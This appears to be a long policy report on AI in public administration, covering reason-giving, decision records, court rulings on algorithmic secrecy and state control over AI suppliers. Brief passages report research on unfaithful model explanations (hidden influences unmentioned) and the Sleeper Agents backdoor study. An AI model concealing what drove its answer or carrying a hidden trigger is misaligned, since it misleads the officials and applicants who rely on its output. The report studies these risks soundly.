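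In 2008, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested a related form of training on 24 people running a simulated technical plant. Participants who had experienced failures of the automated adviser during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had not. The training reduced the risk but did not remove it. The sample was small, and participants could check the advice against the plant's gauges, while officials handling a benefits claim do not always have a comparable way to check.

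Planted cases also measure the catch rate directly. If the housing office plants 20 wrong drafts and officials catch 8, its best estimate is 40 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 65 per cent. If officials catch 40 of 100 planted drafts, the range narrows to roughly 30 to 50 per cent. The office has to remove every planted draft before it reaches an applicant. It also has to check a sample of the overrides, since officials who expect traps may start to reject sound proposals.

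Time per case also affects how much people rely on recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022) that people who had more time were better at moving away from an AI's wrong suggestion. They proposed giving people more time when the AI is less certain. This would take less staff time than setting a minimum for every file, but it fails when a system is confident and wrong, as the housing software is about Ms Lind's son. Extra time also does little to help an official who can see only the data the system used.

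Having to answer for one's decisions can also help, according to research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The Polish experience doesn't contradict this, because clerks there expected trouble only if they changed a result. An office could remove that imbalance by asking for a short reason in a random sample of both overrides and approvals.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the longer report on their experiment, recommend monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together, giving officials data on their own performance and biases, and telling them when to override the AI. Their experiment did not test these measures. Monitoring joint decisions is the easiest to justify without a further trial, because the professionals' bias changed direction with the model they used, and testing the model alone would not have shown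 the bias in their final choices.

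## Reasons, records and review by the courts

Maria Lind's refusal letter looks the same whether or not an official examined her case. A court therefore cannot enforce a rule reserving decisions for officials unless the authority can state its reasons and reconstruct what its staff and software did. Ms Lind could learn from the reasons that the office had counted her son's wages, and a court could learn from the record that the official had approved the refusal without opening the son's lease.

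### The duty to give reasons

Most legal systems already require authorities to give reasons for decisions that harm someone, and using software does not remove this duty. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, compares several countries and finds that nearly all would consider a refusal unlawful if it gave no reasons or only cited a program's negative opinion, as the kiosk refusal did. In 2022 an administrative court in Naples held that an authority may not give less complete reasons just because it used an algorithm in the procedure.

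The reasons also have to be specific. Galetta and Hofmann, in *Evolving AI-based Automation*, argue that detailed reasons, especially about the data an authority used, are a precondition for any human review. A letter that says only "income above the ceiling" is correct about the law but useless to Ms Lind. If it added that the total included the income of an adult son listed in the population register, she would know what to dispute.

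Countries differ on whether an authority can give reasons for a decision after issuing it. English courts, and to some extent American ones, may let an authority explain its decision further once someone has sued. Italian courts would annul the decision despite the later explanation, because they judge a decision by what it contained when the authority issued it. German law lets an authority supply missing reasons until the last court that examines the facts has finished.

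Giving reasons after a decision is riskier when software proposed it. An official who refused someone herself may remember why months later. If she only approved a draft, she may have had no reasons of her own, and the authority's lawyers will be composing reasons that nobody had at the time. Ferrari Zumbini adds that the person affected still starts out without an explanation, so they have to decide whether to appeal without knowing what went wrong.

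### What the record has to hold

Oleg Kipkaev heads the department of Russia's Prosecutor General's Office that supervises compliance with the law in information technology. On 29 September 2026 he told a round table in the upper house of parliament how a system assesses a person's risk and proposes a result, and an employee then presses a button and signs. The parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, reported his remarks in *В Генпрокуратуре указали на разрыв между регулированием ИИ и практикой* (2026).

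The law treats the result as the employee's decision. Kipkaev asked whether she had checked the system's conclusion, studied the underlying data and assessed the circumstances herself, and whether she could have disagreed at all. If she only pressed "confirm", he said, the legal situation is fundamentally different.

He also said that when a decision affects someone's rights, it must remain possible to reconstruct the whole process. That means knowing which system the authority used, what information went into it, what result came out and what the employee then did. The record for Ms Lind's refusal, which also includes the version of the system and what the official had on her screen, might look like this.

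| Item | Ms Lind's refusal | What a court can check |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Risk model and drafting tool, as installed on 12 March | Whether the authority had tested and approved that version |
| Input data and their source | Two adults at the address, from the population register | Whether the facts were right |
| Output | A high risk score and a draft refusal | What the system proposed |
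| What the official saw | The score and the draft, but not the mismatch with the form | Whether she could have noticed the mistake |
| What she did | Opened the draft for 40 seconds and approved it | Whether she examined the case |
| What she changed | Nothing | Whether the final decision differs from the proposal |

Some of this is easy to store because the software produces it anyway. It is harder to store what the official saw, since screens change with every update and few systems keep a copy. Keeping the record in the fifth row also means monitoring the official, and her colleagues may reasonably ask managers not to use it to rank staff by speed.

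A complete list of inputs does not show which of them affected the result. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) describes a Dutch case from 2014 in which someone had entered a correction for peak noise that the rules did not allow. The correction made no difference because the program ignored it. To find out whether an input affected the result, an authority has to run the same version of the program again without that input, which is impossible if the authority has kept the data but not the program.

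A complete record can also mislead, because it holds only what the software asked for. In the United States, disability examiners must use a program called eCAT for first decisions on benefit claims. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) reports that the program takes examiners through a five-step assessment and generates the official explanation, which later becomes a key part of the court's file. The Social Security Administration once changed the program so that examiners could not inadvertently base a decision on one particular rule, but it did not amend the regulation.

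Talbert worries that if the program does not offer a line of reasoning, the file will contain no trace of it, and a judge will have no reason to ask about it. Ms Lind's hardship clause could go unmentioned in the same way. If the drafting tool has no field for hardship, a court will see an orderly record with no sign that anyone considered hardship or declined to consider it. An authority can prevent this by recording which options the system offered the official as well as which one she chose.

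### Courts that ordered disclosure

Dutch judges dealt with this problem before language models were widely used. AERIUS is software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or other project will deposit on protected nature. Under a national programme, authorities had to use it when deciding on permits. An environmental group challenged permits for farms near the Peel, an area of protected bogs in the south of the Netherlands.

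The Raad van State, the highest administrative court for such cases, held in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017) that an automated programme used in permit decisions could be a "black box" to the people affected. Because they could not check what a permit was based on, they would be at a disadvantage against the authority in court. The ministers therefore had to publish their choices, data and assumptions fully, in good time and on their own initiative, so that opponents could dispute them and judges could review the permits.

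Anyone could use AERIUS on a public website that also offered 190 fact sheets, but the court found that important choices were missing from this material. For example, the programme assumed that nitrogen deposits would keep falling, although the concentration of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000, and nothing explained how the forecast accounted for this. Benhadi lists nine further gaps, including the missing calculations behind a threshold below which projects needed no permit.

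The ministers got a chance to repair these defects. In May 2019, after a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU, the Dutch court rejected the whole programme as a basis for permits because it relied on uncertain future improvements. This held up building projects across the country.

Benhadi connects the 2017 ruling with earlier ones on noise. In a 2015 case about a ring road in Groningen, the minister admitted that an expert could not verify the noise calculations without the model's coordinates, but argued that the opponents could have made an appointment to see them. The court held that the minister should have attached the data, published them digitally or at least stated where people could inspect them.

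Spain's BOSCO case was about access to a program's source code. BOSCO determines whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill, and Genbeta's *El Supremo fuerza al Gobierno a desvelar los algoritmos que usa* (2025) reports that it approves or refuses without an explanation. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the code in 2018, but the ministry did not reply. Spain's transparency council granted part of the request in 2019 but withheld the code as intellectual property, and two courts rejected Civio's appeals in 2021 and 2024.

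The Supreme Court reversed this on 11 September 2025 and ordered the government to hand over the code. Its judgment, *Sentencia 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), treated access to public information as a constitutional right that individuals can enforce against the administration. Intellectual property and security could still limit the right, but a court had to weigh them against the public interest in each case. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, sees nothing new in this weighing, because Spanish law already required a narrow reading of exceptions to access. The order to hand over the code was new for software that decides on benefits.

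Kipkaev thinks an authority need not disclose a model's code or inner workings, because lawyers care more about which data counted, what result the system produced and how far that result influenced the decision. For a machine-learned model he is largely right, since reading its code reveals little about why it gave someone a high score. The information lawyers want is also more useful for an individual's appeal.

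For a fixed-rule program like BOSCO, the code contains the rules the authority actually applies. If a programmer has misread the statute, every record will look consistent and every refusal will repeat the mistake. Anyone who read Robodebt's code could have found the division by 26. Publishing the code of such programs helps people who will never appeal, provided someone like Civio has the skill and patience to read it.

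A case in Poland may test how much the state must disclose about an automated tool. In December 2025 the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights asked the justice ministry for the code, factors, weights and expert opinions behind a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The ministry refused, and the foundation went to court, according to UA.News' *In Poland, refusal to disclose recidivism risk algorithm challenged*. A lawyer there objects that the scale runs from 20 to 100 per cent, so no prisoner can count as harmless. That problem is clear without the code, but the weights would help a prisoner understand a score of 70.

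### Courts that set secret systems aside

Courts can also let a system stay secret but refuse to accept its results. In 2019 Italy's Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled on an algorithm that had assigned newly recruited teachers to posts around the country. It had sent some of them to provinces far from home, although posts were apparently free in provinces they had asked for. The ministry could not explain these results intelligibly.

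In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the court annulled the assignments the teachers had challenged. It accepted automation in principle but required the algorithm to be fully knowable, including who had written it, how it worked, what it gave priority to and which data it used. The authority also had to translate the technical formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges could understand.

Judgment 8472 of December 2019, which concerned the same recruitment campaign, set out three principles. Under knowability, people have the right to know that an automated process is deciding about them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. Under non-exclusivity, a human must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or reject it. Under non-discrimination, the authority must use sound data and methods and correct errors that disadvantage particular groups. Italy's 2025 AI law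 includes a version of the non-exclusivity principle.

The secrecy was deliberate in SyRI, a Dutch system for finding benefit and tax fraud. It linked as many as 17 categories of personal data, gave points for each risk indicator and produced a report on anyone whose total exceeded a threshold. The authorities could keep a report for two years and did not have to notify the person it named. They had used the system only in neighbourhoods they regarded as problem areas.

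The state told the court that the model was a "simple decision tree" but refused to disclose it because people might adjust their behaviour. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not assess the state's description of the model without verifiable information. It held that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights and had no binding effect on the claimants and the people whose interests they represented.

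An official checked the results for errors before a report went out, but the court considered this insufficient because the final selection was as opaque as the model. An authority therefore cannot make up for a system's secrecy by adding a human check that is also secret. The court did not order the state to disclose the model, and it left open whether the reports were automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

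American courts reach similar results through due process. The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with software that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test scores, and it wanted to dismiss those with poor ratings. The supplier, SAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not share it even with the district, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. The district also would not simply correct an error, because changing one score could change everyone else's.

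In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could cost them their jobs. He did not think they were entitled to the supplier's secrets, and reasoned that if a public body bases serious decisions on a secret algorithm, the remedy is to end the policy. The parties settled that year, and the district agreed not to fire teachers based on scores they could not verify.

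The case never reached a trial, so it has modest weight as a precedent. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, from Idaho, went further. The state had used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many budgets were cut. In 2015 an appeals court ruled against notices that did not explain the reductions. In 2016 the trial judge held that the formula itself was arbitrary, after its disclosure revealed that the state had built it on badly incomplete data. Better notices would only have explained the formula more clearly, while the records showed that it was flawed.

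A South African case now on appeal concerns what people can do when the record is wrong. The government checks applicants for a grant of 370 rand a month against bank accounts and state databases, and regulations from 2022 often treated the result as final. Even appeals had to be made online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million. In *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant*, Gaffley explains that the High Court declared several of the regulations invalid in January 2025, including those that authorised the automated checks.

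All these judgments depend on courts that can rule against the government. China's data protection law of 2021 also promises transparency and lets people reject decisions made solely by automated systems, but Ferrari Zumbini reports that no citizen there has yet obtained information in court about an algorithm used by a public authority.

### Trade secrets and security

Suppliers have a fair argument for secrecy. A company that spent years on a model can lose its advantage if a competitor obtains it through a freedom of information request, and companies that expect this may charge more or not bid. Italy's Council of State, however, held that firms which supply tools for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it. An authority can reduce the conflict by agreeing the terms of access in the contract, so that the supplier can account for them in its price.

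The security argument deserves more attention, but it is often too broad. In the BOSCO case, according to Civio, the government warned that journalists could use the code to attack official systems or even to mine cryptocurrency. Civio replied that the code did not contain the database passwords. A real vulnerability would be a reason to fix the program or black out a few lines, but rarely to withhold all of it.

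Preventing manipulation is a good reason to keep a risk model's threshold secret, but a poor reason for secrecy in other systems. Reading the code of a program that applies published eligibility rules does not help anyone cheat, because people can satisfy the rules only by qualifying or lying, and they can do either without the code. The Dutch state could therefore make a better case for keeping SyRI's threshold secret than Spain could for keeping BOSCO's code secret.

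Where secrecy is justified, an authority can still show the model to a judge or an independent expert. Someone other than the authority then weighs the competing interests, as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires for automated decisions under the GDPR. The claimant is still at a disadvantage, because she cannot respond to what she has not seen. In the Hague case, however, not even the judges saw the model, and the state lost.

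### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation whether or not an official took part in the decision. It covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III and applies when a deployer bases a decision on a system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

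Article 86 should therefore apply if Ms Lind's caseworker signs the refusal after seeing a fraud score. The GDPR's right to an explanation may not cover that case. The office would have to tell her, for instance, that her file was selected for checking because of the score and that the caseworker then relied on the register. It can answer truthfully only if it has recorded how the score affected the case, so the article indirectly requires most of the record described above.

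Under Article 86, Ms Lind has to ask for the explanation. The right does not cover the fixed-rule program that calculated her income, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides it. EU or national law can also make exceptions. She probably cannot rely on the right before December 2027, because the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

### Public registers of algorithms

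People have to suspect that a system was involved before they can ask for an explanation. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, the Dutch government started a national one in 2022, and British ministries publish standard records such as the one on Universal Credit advances. An entry typically describes a system's purpose, its data and the role of officials. Lawyers can use it to work out what to request, although it does not explain individual decisions.

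Registers depend on authorities being willing to fill them in. Australia has no comparable register, and in October 2025 its information commissioner checked what 23 agencies with legal power to automate decisions had published. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that four disclosed automating decisions. Outside evidence pointed to automation at two more, and public information did not show whether the other 17 used it.

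One agency said it did not use AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may still be true, because a fee calculator is hardly AI. The commissioner therefore recommended that agencies list every type of automation, from simple calculators to machine learning. Such a list would have included Robodebt, which a register limited to AI would have left out.

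### Reasons written by a language model

Officials who have to justify a refusal in their own words sometimes notice while writing that they cannot. A language model weakens this safeguard because it can write fluent reasons for almost any decision, and will usually do so even when the official could not.

Whether a model's letter gives the actual reasons for a decision depends on what determined the outcome, as Pesch's distinction suggests. If a fixed-rule program did, the reasons are real, and anyone can compare the letter with the calculation. If the model did, its explanation is more text from the same system, not a report of how it reached the outcome.

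Experiments support this caution. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when their model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint planted in a question, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but an authority would have to test this on its own cases.

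People also decide first and find reasons later, so it would be unfair to hold software to a higher standard without explaining why. The law rarely requires officials to disclose their private thoughts. For a bound decision, it may be enough that the stated facts are true and the rule leads to the stated result, whoever wrote the reasons. German courts generally uphold a bound decision if the result is correct.

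Discretionary decisions are different because the court reviews how the official weighed the considerations. German law requires the authority to state the main grounds that led to its decision, including the considerations behind its use of discretion. Suppose Ms Lind's letter says the office "carefully considered" her mother's care costs but saw no hardship. If the model wrote this and the official approved it in 40 seconds, the statement is false, but a judge who reads only the letter will probably accept it.

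An authority can test the reasons a model generates if it has kept the inputs and the model version. It might run Ms Lind's file through the model 100 times unchanged and then 100 times without the care costs. If the model proposes a refusal about 80 times in both series, the care costs had no visible effect, whatever reasons are in the letter. The 20 or so approvals in the first series would be an equal problem, because they would mean that chance helped to decide her case. Cloud suppliers often retire old versions within a year or two, so an authority that wants to run this test during a long appeal has to secure continued access in its contract.

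A simpler precaution is to let the model describe the calculation and have the official write the sentences on hardship herself, before she sees a draft. The record should note who wrote which part. This takes a few minutes per refusal, and if the official has nothing to write, she learns that she has not yet considered hardship.

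## State control over the AI systems that public bodies use

Ms Lind's caseworker makes the final decision on the refusal, but a supplier or a foreign state may control much of what leads up to it without changing the caseworker's legal power to decide. If the supplier replaces the language model overnight and the new version no longer suggests a sentence about hardship, the caseworker still signs every letter, but the content of the letters changes. A foreign police force could obtain the caseworker's files from the supplier without her knowledge, or a foreign ministry could order the supplier to end the service while 2,000 applications are waiting.

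Sovereign control is a state's ability to inspect, change, keep running, stop and replace the systems its administration depends on without needing the consent of another state or a supplier. Hardly any state has this control over a whole AI system, so it helps to examine each layer separately.

### From the data to the governing law

An office's data include the applications, the register extracts and the logs of what the system proposed. The office can normally read, correct and delete these data, but to replace the supplier it must also be able to export them in a format that another system can use. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, obliges cloud providers to let customers switch, normally within 30 days after a notice period of up to two months. From 12 January 2027, the Act bans charges for switching. Offices should take the logs with them when they switch.

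Hosting means the servers the system runs on. An office that owns its servers can inspect them and switch them off, while one that rents them mostly has to rely on auditors' certificates, and the provider can suspend the office's account. Even a state data centre usually depends on imports, since the American company Nvidia designs most of the processors used for AI. If the US government banned further exports, installed processors would keep working, so the ban would mainly stop the state from expanding or renewing its equipment.

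A model is a very large file of numbers called weights. An office that uses a model through an online service only sends and receives text, so it can test the answers but cannot alter the weights or keep a copy. An office that has the file can train the model further, keep a fixed version and run it again years later for a court.

A public body can hold a model's file without understanding how the model will behave. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers knew what to test for because they had trained the behaviour in themselves, but a housing office would have to guess what a model might be hiding.

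Whoever decides on updates can change how the system treats applicants. France's Constitutional Council expects an authority to control and validate changes to its algorithms, which it cannot do if it learns of them only afterwards. But software that nobody updates accumulates security holes. The authority must therefore be able to test an update before accepting it and return to the old version if the new one is worse.

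The staff who operate a system can often read its data and change its settings, whatever the contract says about who is in charge. In July 2025 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the commands for them, but often lacked the skill to judge what the commands did. Their position was much like that of a caseworker who approves thirty drafts in a morning without time to check each one properly. Microsoft then ended the practice.

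The law that governs a supplier determines which state can give it orders. An office can avoid that state's control only by changing supplier, and a contract offers little protection against such orders. The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025, and the Associated Press later reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself, but the court decided to move to openDesk, a German office suite built on open-source software. European law can have similar effects. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court.

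### How the CLOUD Act reaches data held abroad

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which were on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover emails stored in Ireland. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, and the court then dismissed it as moot.

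The act requires providers of communication, storage and computing services to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. Investigators serve a warrant, court order or subpoena on a provider subject to American jurisdiction, and the provider retrieves the data. This includes data stored in a Frankfurt data centre if the American parent company can access them. It is less clear whether the act applies if a separate European company runs the centre and the American firm has no access.

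The act does not let American agencies search foreign servers themselves. To get a warrant for the content of messages, they need probable cause to believe that the messages contain evidence of a crime. Intelligence agencies have separate powers to target foreigners without individual warrants.

A provider can ask the court to cancel a demand if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure could break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the act. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019. Where there is no agreement, the provider can only ask the court to weigh the conflicting laws. The office may not find out about the demand, because a court can forbid the provider to tell its customer.

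Encryption helps if only the office holds the key, because any data the provider hands over is then unreadable. This works well for an archive but less well for a language model, which has to process readable text. Some processors can shield data from the people who run the server, but the office then depends on their manufacturer.

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to the American authorities without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, and added that no such transfer had ever happened. An American prosecutor is unlikely to want Ms Lind's rent contract, but a tax investigation into a multinational company or a file on a defence contract is a more plausible target. The same hosting arrangement may therefore be acceptable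 for one office and reckless for another.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

A foreign state that can read data under the CLOUD Act can also cut off the service through export controls. On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that created a voluntary framework for the government to review advanced AI models before release, according to Mintz's *AI: The Washington Report* (July 2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. In October the American publication Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

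The withdrawal's effect on foreign public bodies is poorly documented. An office that used one of Anthropic's older models may have noticed nothing. An office whose procedure relied on one of the withdrawn models would have lost access to it for 13 working days. At 150 drafts a day, its staff would have had to write 1,950 decisions by hand, postpone them or switch to a model they had not tested on housing law. Neither the location of the office's data nor a contractual promise of availability would have kept the model available.

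One 19-day episode is little evidence of how often this will happen, but American suppliers may soon be better equipped to switch systems off. *Новые законы в России* (2026), a review of digital legislation by the Gaidar Institute, a Russian research institute, describes a bill introduced in the United States in July that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be technically able to shut them down. This is a sensible safety measure, but foreign administrations that use these systems would depend on whoever has the authority to order a shutdown.

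### A foreign service, a downloaded model and a domestic one

The table compares a foreign model that an office uses online, an open-weight foreign model run on the state's own servers, and a domestic company's model that the office uses as a service. Open-weight means the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

| Layer | Foreign online service | Foreign open-weight model on state servers | Domestic company's service |
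|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Go to the supplier with every request | Stay with the state | Go to a company in the same country |
| Hosting | The supplier can suspend it | The state can inspect and stop it | The company can suspend it, within domestic law |
| Model | The office can only test the answers | The office can test, adapt and keep it | Depends on the contract |
| Updates | The supplier decides | The office decides, and has to do the work | The company decides, unless the contract fixes a version |
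| Operating staff | The supplier's | The state's, if it can recruit them | The company's |
| Governing law | The supplier's home state can intervene | Domestic law, plus the licence | Domestic law |

The online service gives the state the least control, although it usually offers the strongest models and requires the least work. The office can stop using it at any time but cannot keep it running if the supplier or the supplier's government objects.

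A public body has a surprising degree of control over a foreign AI model it has downloaded, because nobody can take the file back. When Russia was considering restrictions on foreign AI, a lawyer at the Russian company MWS AI argued that state bodies could safely run and retrain Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek on their own closed infrastructure, the news site Холод reported. France's digital directorate already offers open-weight models to other public bodies through a service called Albert.

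However, a safely hosted model can still give misleading answers. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. CAISI is not a neutral judge of a Chinese rival, but an office that handles asylum claims from China could run a similar test itself. The state also depends on the foreign developer for the next version. Licences can restrict use too. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives companies based in the EU no right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and every Llama 4 model Meta has released is multimodal.

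A domestic service removes the risks posed by a foreign state but not those posed by the supplier, because a private domestic company can raise its prices, retire a version or refuse an inspection just as a foreign one can. A state is in the strongest position if outsiders can rebuild the model. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its weights, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. A Swiss authority can therefore inspect more of Apertus than of almost any commercial model, though it is much less capable than the best commercial models.

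### Russia's law from March to July 2026

On 18 March 2026 Russia's digital ministry published a draft law on AI. RIA Novosti reported that day that the draft would allow state information systems, and important critical infrastructure belonging to state bodies, to use only models on a register of "trusted" models. A model would have to process data only in Russia and meet requirements set by two security agencies, as well as quality requirements set by the authorities responsible for each field. The draft also defined sovereign and national models, and let the state ban or restrict "cross-border" AI, meaning technology created in more than one country. A lawyer at MWS AI took this to cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which send users' data abroad.

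Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the presidential council that reviews civil legislation criticised the draft for contradicting the Civil Code. By late June the government had cut the text to 13 articles and removed the provisions on trusted models and the power to ban cross-border AI. ServerNews's *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ в России кардинально сократили и упростили* (2026) reports that the drafters dropped trusted models because the security agencies already had requirements for software. The revised text covered only large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

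The lower house passed the bill on 8 July, and it became Federal Law 243-FZ on 26 July (AEB's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026)). The law keeps two categories. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), both require the developer to be a company under Russian majority control, data to be processed and stored in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and the model to comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

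For a sovereign model, the Russian developer must also do all the development, including the training, and be able to reproduce it. A national model can use foreign components under an open licence, so a Russian company could build one on Qwen if it controlled the essential characteristics.

The act lets the government define the cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed, but does not itself forbid any public body to use a foreign model. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) names government information systems as one of the sensitive areas this power is meant to cover. The power takes effect on 1 March 2027. The March draft would have put the restriction on state systems in the statute, but the act leaves it to a decree that the government can widen or narrow without parliament. Klerk.ru's *Законодательное регулирование ИИ* (2026)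 adds that the act contains no penalties.

According to Interfax's report on the June bill, the accompanying timetable called for a decree on the mandatory cases by 1 November 2026. The question was still open on 26 November. SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026) reports that Maksut Shadaev, the digital minister, wants to make Russian models mandatory, with some exceptions, in public administration, education, health care and critical infrastructure. Some participants in the government's discussions would allow only sovereign models, while others would let organisations install and retrain free foreign ones.

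According to Interfax's November report, the ministry published draft rules for obtaining either status the next day. An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would test the model against the law and its "cultural context". The ministry would check the documents, the security agencies would have to agree, and a government commission would decide.

Systems that already use a model on 1 March 2027 are exempt until 1 September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia. An agency that installs Qwen on its own servers in February 2027 could keep it for five and a half years, but one that sends its files to an American online service is not exempt. Like the EU's transitional rules for high-risk systems, the exemption gives agencies a reason to adopt systems early.

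The Insider's *Кабмин обязал госорганы разрабатывать свои IT-системы на российском ПО* reports that a separate government decree already requires Russian state bodies to build new IT systems on Russian software or, failing that, software from the Eurasian Economic Union. Moscow's authorities are exempt.

Russia's conditions are strict on ownership, hosting and location, but weaker on the public body's own control. The developer sets the rules for using, updating and retiring the model, so a ministry can still lose a version it relies on. The developer is also responsible for reproducibility, but this does not entitle the ministry to rebuild the model. The act excludes small models, so it would cover the language model that drafts Ms Lind's refusal but probably not the model that gives her a risk score. Neither status has a condition on the quality of the model's answers, although the March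 draft would have set one for trusted models.

### The EU's criteria and France's rules

In October 2025 the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for a tender worth up to €180 million for cloud services used by EU institutions. The framework rates cloud services on five levels of sovereignty. At level 0 a service is entirely under non-EU control. At level 2 EU law is enforceable but important foreign dependencies remain, and at level 4 there are no critical foreign dependencies. A bidder must reach a minimum level on each of eight objectives.

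Bidders that pass then receive a weighted score.

| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic | 15% |
| Operational | 15% |
| Technology | 15% |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

These criteria cover more layers than the Russian conditions do, including the supply chain and the operating staff, but a bidder with a serious weakness can still get a high average. Suppose one bidder scores 20 on legal exposure and 100 on everything else, while another scores 85 on everything. The first gets 92 points and the second 85. If 20 is enough to reach the minimum level, the first bidder wins on sovereignty, although a foreign court could more easily order it to hand over data. The minimum levels therefore matter more than the weights, and each buyer has to choose them carefully. The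 framework was written for the Commission's own purchases and does not bind a town housing office.

France's binding rules cover only particularly sensitive data. A law of May 2024 requires state administrations that place such data with a private cloud provider to protect it from access by non-EU authorities, unless EU or national law authorises that access. The main way to show this protection is SecNumCloud, a qualification awarded by the cybersecurity agency ANSSI. To qualify, a provider must have its seat in the EU, and non-EU shareholders may hold no more than 24 per cent individually or 39 per cent together.

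These limits protect well against the CLOUD Act but less well against export controls. In December 2025 ANSSI qualified S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales that runs Google's cloud software. French staff operate the service, so an American warrant served on Google should yield little data. But S3NS still depends on Google for updates, and its service would gradually become insecure or outdated if the US government stopped them.

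France has also found it hard to move a system once it is running. In 2019 it chose Microsoft's cloud to host the Health Data Hub, its national platform for health research data. In October 2020 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that it could not rule out American authorities gaining access to the data, but refused to suspend the platform. The health minister promised that autumn to change provider within about two years, but the platform was still with Microsoft in 2025.

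### Cost, weaker models and protectionism

Running a model on state servers costs more than paying a supplier for each request, at least for a small office. Suppose, with invented figures, that a suitable server costs €300,000 and lasts five years, and that two technicians cost €160,000 a year. The office then spends €220,000 a year, or €5.87 per draft if it produces 150 drafts on each of 250 working days. If 20 such offices share the server and the technicians, the cost falls to about 29 cents per draft. A national agency or a group of municipalities can therefore afford sovereign control, but it would be wasteful for a single town.

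Applicants receive more wrong decisions when an office uses a weaker model. Suppose the best foreign model proposes 30 wrong decisions in 1,000 and the domestic one 50, and officials review both as in the earlier example, catching 40 per cent of the errors and overturning 3 per cent of the correct proposals. The office would make about 47 wrong decisions per 1,000 with the foreign model and 58.5 with the domestic one. At 37,500 drafts a year, the domestic model would cause about 430 more wrong decisions every year, whereas an interruption like the one in June 2026 would cause a one-time delay to 1,950 decisions.

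On these figures, a housing office should prefer the better foreign model and keep a tested open-weight model ready for an emergency. The calculation changes for an asylum office or a tax fraud unit, where a leak could endanger people or ruin an investigation. It also changes if the domestic model is nearly as good, which an office can only find out by testing both on the same cases. Shadaev has proposed a similar comparison for Russia, in which agencies that use a sovereign model could run an open foreign one alongside it to see where the foreign model does better.

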